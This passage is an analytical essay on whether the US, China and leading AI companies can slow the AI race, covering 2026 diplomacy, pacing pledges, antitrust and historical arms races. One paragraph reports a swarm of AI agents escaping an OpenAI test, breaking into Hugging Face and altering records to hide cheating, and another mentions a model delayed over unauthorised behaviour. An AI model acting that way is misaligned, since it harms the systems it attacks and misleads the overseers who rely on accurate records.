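Washington ran something like the first of these tests when it allowed H200 sales to China. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China wanting to build its own chips. A government that thought AGI was two years away would surely have bought the H200s and worried about self-sufficiency later. China also seems to have kept its computing power spread out and its rules in place. Nobody can run the last test yet.

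None of this evidence is conclusive. Bessent is an interested witness, and Chinese companies may have ordered few H200s partly because they could rent better chips in Malaysia. If so, orders should rise now that renting has become harder. The demand for rented chips also shows that some Chinese companies want far more computing power than they have at home. Most likely, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI while their government has other priorities. The American arrangement is similar, except that American companies have much more money and Beijing could redirect its companies more easily than Washington could redirect its own.

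If the AI race is a stag hunt, America's best choice depends on whether China is sprinting, which is not true if it is a prisoner's dilemma. People who cite China's ambitions to justify an American sprint are therefore implicitly treating the race as a stag hunt. Evidence that China is not sprinting should make them more willing to hold back.

Those who see China as a potential racer could reply that nobody has ever seen how it behaves when it leads. If American companies stopped, their Chinese rivals might catch up within a few months, and Beijing would have to decide for the first time whether to let them take the lead. It might do so even though it had never set out to win. This is the best argument for treating China as a potential racer. It supports a pause that China joins over one that America attempts alone, but it gives no reason to speed up.

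If Chinese officials see AI as another form of electricity, they should expect to lose little by coming second. Suppose that in the RAND model the first country to build AGI gets 10 and the second gets 9. With a careful country's chance of beating a hasty one still at 30 percent, the gain from speed is only 0.2, so a shared harm of 0.3 would make joint restraint stable. But these officials may also see little danger in AI. If they put the harm at 0.1, they would still prefer to accelerate.

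### Has Beijing changed its mind?

The clearest change in the second half of 2026 was in how Xi spoke about the danger of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he said that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", countries must keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI "always under human control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents this speech alongside earlier Chinese statements. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligence, so it had a reason to pick the most encouraging statements.

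Its list shows that the worry was not new. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores, if countries went on competing recklessly. By July 2026 China's leader was expressing this worry too, in a prepared speech to a large audience.

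A country that is behind in AI gives up little by making such statements, because any limit on the most powerful AI would bind American companies first, and China might use the time to catch up. Rapley wrote that, in Beijing's view, Americans who feared their own AI were welcome to slow it down, but China had no intention of slowing down for their sake. Trump had also refused to slow down, because of China, so each government was leaving it to the other to hold back.

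Stronger evidence of a change would be an action that required Beijing to spend money or give up secrecy, such as letting foreign inspectors into China's largest data centres or stopping a Chinese company from training a model. The most alarming sign in the other direction would be an order for DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies to pool their chips. Such an order would be difficult to hide, because the companies' customers would notice that there was less computing power to rent.

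### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI. Their only previous official dialogue, in May 2024, produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, Xi and Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found this gap remarkable given how quickly AI was advancing and how many incidents it was causing.

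When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no date or agenda for the talks.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before he arrived, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to China's account of the leaders' talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The lists of results that both governments published on 26 September are the best record of what they agreed on AI in 2026.

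The two governments' lists match closely. The White House list, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses the same wording, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both lists also include a further exchange by or in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not mention that agreement or use the term. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for some caution about agreements that only one government reports.

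Neither list explains what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but that it was unclear what would make either side use it. By 17 November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

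American officials also tried to limit what the dialogue might become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The Shenzhen talks

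On 10 November Bessent described what he wanted from the leaders' next meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to set up the channel for alerts and share their methods for testing advanced models before release. The meeting went ahead even though Trump's administration announced its new restrictions on renting chips on the day he left for Asia. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, had helped to write the restrictions.

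Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reports of what they agreed about AI are less detailed than those from September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "joint guardrails" and notes that he offered no details. Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

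Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how it would work. For instance, nobody had said which military actions were major, or whether a human who approved a thousand targets in a minute would count as involved.

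### How much room for choice?

Nothing the two governments are known to have agreed to in 2026 would slow AI development in either country. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Rivals can cooperate on some matters and still compete as hard as before, so these talks don't refute people who think the race is inevitable, unless they also think that rivals can't cooperate on anything.

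Communication between the United States and China might still matter if one government used it to warn the other that an AI system had nearly escaped control. In the games described earlier, a government that sees little danger in AI will race, and its rival will then race too, however worried it is. A frank warning might change the first government's mind, but its rival would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and neither government has promised to do that.

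Past experience suggests the dialogue could at least survive. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommended copying the regular meetings the two countries' militaries hold to avoid accidents at sea. They found that such talks last when they are held on a schedule, limited to a narrow subject and useful to both sides.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* emphasises a practical obstacle to going further: neither government has an institution that can test AI models, understands both national security and industry, and has the ear of its leader. Even if Trump and Xi agreed to a limit tomorrow, it isn't clear which officials would work out the details or enforce them. Building such institutions would take more than a few weeks, so leaders who may want a limit in 2028 would have to start preparing well before then.

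In 2026 Xi publicly asked for international rules against loss of control, while Trump turned down new guardrails, citing America's lead. Their positions cast doubt on the argument, common among advocates of racing, that a slowdown is impossible because China would never agree to one. Xi may have been bluffing, and he might have refused any rule that let inspectors into Chinese data centres or froze China in second place. But the United States is not known to have made him an offer that would test this. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

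## Do competing AI companies have a choice?

Heads of AI companies often say they keep building a technology they consider dangerous because, if a careful developer stopped, a less careful one would take its customers, investors and best researchers. They argue that the careful company would collapse and that people who worried less about powerful AI would build it about as soon anyway. Amodei made part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

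The argument that a company has no choice but to compete combines two claims, that stopping would ruin the company and that it would change nothing in the wider world. Either could be true without the other. A small developer might lose everything by stopping and make no difference, while a leader whose methods everyone copies might slow the whole industry and survive. Most real decisions are also less drastic than stopping, such as holding back one model for a month or starting to train the next one later.

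### How companies differ from countries

Unlike the United States and China, American AI companies are subject to a government that could limit all of them at once. If it did, a company could be careful without losing ground to its American rivals.

Without a law, coordination is harder for the companies than for two countries because there are more companies. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, a country should hold back if it is at least 53 percent sure that its rival will. If a company with four rivals needs to be equally sure that all four will hold back, it has to be about 85 percent sure of each one, assuming they decide independently. A start-up left out of the arrangement could also undermine it.

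A company has less reason than a country to fear losing an AI race, so it has less to gain from speed. A company that comes second can still sell its products, copy the leader's methods or merge with the leader, and its shareholders can buy shares in the winner. The people who run AI companies may not see it that way, since they would lose money and also their influence over the technology.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

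Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. People had been proposing a pause since 2023, but he thought it had made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little by slowing down to study them. By 2026 the models could do these things, and studying them could teach researchers a great deal. He believed that even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

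Two developments made that time seem urgent to Amodei. AI was playing a growing role in building better AI, and a swarm of AI agents had launched unauthorised cyberattacks. The agents had escaped from an OpenAI test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. More than 1,200 agents took part, according to the Chinese news report *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (华尔街见闻, 2026). They divided up the work on a message board and altered records to hide their cheating. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

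He did not propose to stop training models. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They might come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
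- **Coordination among democracies.** AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require them at other companies. The limits on progress, which would do the most to slow AI, depended on its competitors, changes to the law and the Chinese government. The evaluators could still help with those limits, because a company is unlikely to slow down because of a rival's promise if nobody can check it.

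### What Altman and Musk did next

Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, posted "Dario is right". Gupta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* that Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Musk's post only expressed agreement, while Altman also promised outside evaluators the same employee-level access.

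OpenAI had already slowed some of its work by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pace of development to its safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that a new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the company's first model to reach this "Critical" level, which requires stronger safeguards. So Altman was partly agreeing to something that OpenAI's accident had forced it to do.

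On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary.

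The accord could spread Amodei's evaluators through the industry, but it does not remove the temptation to race, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine and may gain customers. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

An AI company may generally slow down on its own, but several companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking American antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making deals at their customers' expense. Two competing bakers who agreed to close on Sundays, for example, would be forming a cartel.

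Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer. The complaint cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, but do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

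Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and the plaintiffs pointed out that none existed. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

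In a stag hunt, each player needs to know that the others are willing to hold back. The simplest way for a company to show this is to say so publicly, but whatever the courts decide, the lawsuit already uses such statements as evidence against the people who make them.

Some critics suspect that the companies want an exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption broad enough to cover the pace of development could help established companies avoid competing on price or quality. A narrow exemption for sharing ways to contain dangerous models would be easier to justify, because such sharing does customers little harm.

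Even a well-designed antitrust exemption might not be enough, because it would let companies make an agreement without making them keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by cheating. A law that sets the limit itself would avoid the antitrust problem, could punish cheating, and would cover start-ups that had never signed the agreement.

### What did the delay cost OpenAI?

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company had planned to release it in October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

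OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI's customers waited about two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model, and then got a later version. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall on 17 November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI lost some sales and perhaps a few weeks in first place, but it remained near the top.

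Investors don't seem to have abandoned OpenAI either. Basu noted that, the day after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, though it may not raise that much. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but a company that can raise so much privately gives up less by waiting.

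Rivals kept releasing their own products while OpenAI waited. In October, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked a Google model first, and by mid-November Anthropic was in first place. These releases are weak evidence of whether the companies had slowed their research, because most of the work on a model comes months before its release. But they suggest that a company can't expect its competitors to wait for it.

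Caution isn't always this easy. OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the model, because a business that lets an AI agent into its computer systems doesn't want the agent to do things that nobody authorised. Caution would be harder with a model that customers would like and that seems safe in ordinary use, but which might help build a successor that nobody can control. Most of the harm would fall on people other than the company's customers, so the market would reward the company for going ahead.

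### The race to the top

Anthropic tried a small version of that test in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing of the most advanced models. He also said that Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators and would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future models.

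Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month gap.

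Delaying the training may hurt Anthropic less than it appears to, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and the company can use its chips for other work. Outsiders also cannot know when the training would otherwise have begun, though embedded evaluators could check if they saw the company's original schedule.

Investors took the news well. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. This is weak evidence that the market rewards caution. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so an 8 percent move was not unusual. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not consider a six-week delay ruinous.

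Amodei argues more broadly that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When people chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Staff can also leave a company they consider reckless. A few days before Amodei's September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic itself, saying that industry leaders were "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

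This weakens the argument that a careful company must lose its staff to a careless one. But a practice spreads this way only if recruits, customers or journalists can see it and care about it, and if adopting it hurts a company less than losing them would. Using an outside evaluator meets those conditions better than delaying for a year does. Another problem, which Amodei acknowledged, is that leading gives a company more influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

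Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to join both races. Mowshowitz thought this was a bad trade-off, because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and because Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also worried that some recruits praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

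Whether the bargain is poor depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. If they would be nearly as far along without it, the extra danger is small, and even modest improvements in their safety practices could outweigh it. If Anthropic's leading models spur OpenAI and Google to move months faster, better practices may not make up for the lost time. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that it sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't.

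### Should the leading company write the rules?

In September, Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on terms proposed by the company that was winning. He argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The company went ahead with the sale in November.

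Karpf's most specific criticism concerned the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The government requires those banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company would examine the same data as its employees, some of whom earn $400,000 a year in their first jobs. Karpf expected evaluators who earned a fifth as much to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers paid them equally well, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

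This is a serious objection to relying on invited evaluators, but less so to having them at all. Even an underpaid evaluator can report an incident that a company would rather hide, as long as the company can't block publication. Letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators, and making it illegal for companies to shut them out, would solve the remaining problems.

Karpf was less fair in suggesting that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. The September essay had already called on governments to require evaluators, and the November essay asked for a law that individual states could go beyond. Amodei also wrote that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes carelessly. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points, and added that liability was vital but not enough on its own. For example, a company worth $1.4 trillion can't pay for damage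 greater than that, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

The suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it is harder to dismiss. A law that required only what the company already does would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. But according to Parekh, Amodei's proposed speed limit would legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. That would burden Anthropic too, although equal delays for everyone would also tend to preserve its lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, sensibly argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

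OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each of a series of thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and said that its own pause had hurt it competitively.

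The two leading companies thus agree that common limits are needed, but they have proposed different kinds. Amodei's waiting period is easy to check but does not depend on how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's thresholds would match the danger better, but companies would have a strong incentive to dispute whether they had reached one.

### What one company can do alone

A company's choices depend on how long a delay it is considering and whom it needs to bring along.

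| Measure | Who can adopt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Holding back a faulty model for some weeks** | One company | Rivals keep releasing theirs |
| **Admitting outside evaluators** | One company | It can withdraw their access |
| **Waiting 14 days before using a new model in research** | One company | Too short to slow progress much |
| **Making every company wait 60 to 90 days** | Congress | Does not bind Chinese developers |
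| **Slowing the most advanced AI by a year or more** | The United States and China | Each must be able to check on the other |

OpenAI or Anthropic took or promised each of the first three measures in 2026, without any guarantee that rivals would follow. A company head who says that competition makes caution impossible is therefore wrong about delays of a few weeks. Anthropic may have been freer to delay than most companies because it was ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team can take precautions in proportion to its lead. A company that had fallen behind, or was running out of money, might not survive the same delay.

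One company would find it hard to adopt a wait of 60 to 90 days alone. If the wait delayed each new generation of models by the full period, one generation could erase a three-month lead over a rival. The actual loss would be smaller, because older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait. But a company whose rivals did not wait would fall further behind with every generation. If Congress imposed the same wait on all of them, it would not necessarily change which ones were ahead.

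A law could not do the same for China. By Raschka's estimate, Chinese models were about three months behind the best publicly available American ones. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the gap would close in six months, and safety researchers would have gained only three extra months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but on these numbers, gaining one year would put the American companies nine months behind.

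That calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese developers who learn from American work would probably slow down somewhat if American companies did. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the lead. He argued that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agreed. That argument is a good response to people who oppose a 60-day wait or compulsory evaluators because of China, but it doesn't justify a delay of a year or two, which would probably require China to slow down as well.

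## What do earlier arms races and simulated AI races show?

Both sides of the AI debate cite earlier arms races. Five of these races make a fair test because historians now know what leaders believed about their rivals, what those rivals were really doing, and what alternatives the leaders had.

### Battleships

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Its navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. Britain imported much of its food by sea and saw the German fleet as a threat to its survival. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every older battleship. Those included Britain's own, so Germany could now compete from a nearly equal start.

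In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding and would have at least 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The fear had some basis, since Tirpitz had placed contracts before the German parliament voted the money. Britain had planned to order four new ships that year but ordered eight. In the spring of 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts.

Britain and Germany both looked for a way out of their naval race. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin, where the Germans asked for a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused because neutrality would have left France exposed. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, then suggested that both countries build no battleships for a year, but Germany declined.

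The naval race slowed anyway, because Germany feared the French and Russian armies more than the Royal Navy and needed the money for soldiers. In 1913 Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and Germany about 17.

Advocates of racing can fairly cite the Anglo-German naval race, because Britain outbuilt Germany until Germany gave up. But Germany was a land power, so it could accept a weaker navy without becoming defenseless. A government would find second place much harder to accept in an AI race if it expected the winner to dominate the loser.

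### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, cited an estimate that the entire German project had about 1,000 people. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources a bomb would need. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the scientists were not eager to build a bomb.

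Nobody in Washington could have known this in 1941. British physicists had just worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. Soviet physicists had independently reached a similar figure, and Heisenberg could have done so too. Starting the project was reasonable even if a German bomb was unlikely, given what Hitler might have done with one.

The decision to continue the project is harder to explain as a race. By the end of 1944, an American intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The United States could have stopped or slowed down, but it kept going. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left because the German threat had gone. By then the government had spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion, and it was still at war with Japan.

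The finished bomb then started a race that had hardly existed before. In May 1945 the leaders of the Soviet project were asking for 400 more staff at their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged the Americans and the British to tell Stalin about the bomb and discuss how to control it. An official American committee also recommended telling him. President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive power. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he shared Bohr's view when he began his book on Stalin but no longer held it when he finished. He thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, though more openness might have made the rivalry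 less hostile.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American decision to build a hydrogen bomb is the closest of the five to a decision about superintelligence. The weapon did not exist, nobody was sure that it would work, and its supporters argued that the Soviet Union would build it anyway. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme, considered whether to develop a "Super" bomb. According to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the bomb could destroy 100 square miles or more.

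The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present still opposed such an effort, and they disagreed only about what to do instead.

Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union could build one within a decade and did not believe an American bomb would deter it from trying. They argued that if the Soviets did build and use one, America's large stock of atomic bombs could inflict comparable damage in return.

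The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be confident of a design without exploding it, and instruments would probably detect the explosion. They had good reason to expect detection, since a new American system had just caught the first Soviet atomic test, which Moscow had not announced (Holloway, 1996).

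Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who had worked on the question, later wrote that Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it. When they said yes, he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. But the more important question was whether the Russians would build it if the United States did not. Soviet archives opened in the 1990s provide some evidence on that.

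| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **June 1949** | Research without a commitment to build | Scientists recommend going ahead; Lavrenti Beria, who runs the nuclear project, does not act |
| **January–February 1950** | Truman announces his decision on 31 January | Officials discuss a response within four days; the government orders a bomb on 26 February |
| **November 1952** | Tests a 10-megaton device, too bulky to use as a weapon | Work continues on a simpler design, the "Layer Cake" |
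| **August 1953** | | Tests the Layer Cake, at 0.4 megatons |
| **March 1954** | Tests a 15-megaton device | Scientists infer that a two-stage design must work, and find one by April |
| **November 1955** | | Tests its first two-stage bomb, at 1.6 megatons |

(A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.)

The physicist German Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, concluded from these archives that Soviet leaders held off any new decision on the hydrogen bomb until Truman's announcement. According to Holloway, when Beria sent Stalin the draft orders, he wrote in the accompanying letter that the coming American weapon was the reason for them. The American test of March 1954 also helped Soviet scientists by convincing them that an effective design existed. The American programme therefore affected both when the Soviets decided to build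 the bomb and how soon they found the best way to do it.

Stalin might still not have matched American restraint. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by Goncharov, traced Soviet interest back to 1945. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed account of American ideas, which Soviet leaders took as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. Much of what Fuchs described dated from 1946, and Washington had not decided to build the weapon. Like the British Admiralty, Stalin's government overestimated its rival and reacted accordingly. It ordered a feasibility study, and within months the young physicist Andrei Sakharov had conceived the Layer Cake design.

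Beria's delay in approving the next weapon in 1949 is also ambiguous. He was preoccupied with the first atomic test until August, so the archives show only five months in which he was free to approve it and did not. He may have been waiting for Washington or may not have got round to it.

Sakharov thought American restraint would have failed. He wrote, as quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have tried to exploit it either way. Eisenhower and Sagdeev, in *Sakharov in His Own Words*, noted that he felt closer to Edward Teller, the bomb's chief American advocate, than to Oppenheimer. His testimony carries weight because he later risked his freedom to criticise the Soviet government. But he was a junior scientist in 1950 and was guessing at what Stalin would have done. He also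 had a personal stake in the answer, since he justified his own work by the danger of an American monopoly, as von Hippel (2017) observed.

Stalin would most likely have refused a pledge or broken it, but the Soviets would most likely have got the hydrogen bomb later than they did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) disputed the common claim that they were only ten months behind the United States. They tested a design like the American one three years after the United States did, even though American tests had already shown them it was possible.

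But the case for trying restraint did not depend on Stalin's good faith. The United States had roughly 170 atomic bombs in 1949, when the Soviet Union had only just tested its first. In 1952 the Americans also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 0.5 megatons, more powerful than the Layer Cake. They could have waited for signs of a Soviet hydrogen bomb test and then responded. The weapons scientist Herbert York argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. In terms of the earlier games, the United States would have lost little by being second, so even a small chance of Soviet restraint would have justified the attempt.

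The hydrogen bomb put both countries in greater danger. By Holloway's figures, the American stockpile grew from about 70 megatons in 1953 to thousands of megatons in 1957. Russian weapons scientists later concluded that the United States could not have won a war with its 1953 arsenal, but could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert with its 1957 arsenal. Once the Soviet Union had similar weapons, it could do the same to the United States.

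Soviet and American leaders halted nuclear testing in the late 1950s without a treaty. In 1961 Sakharov urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to maintain the halt. According to von Hippel, Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union needed tests to show that the United States could not intimidate it, and he resumed them.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

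New satellite photographs showed that the missile gap favored the United States. In September 1961 a revised estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

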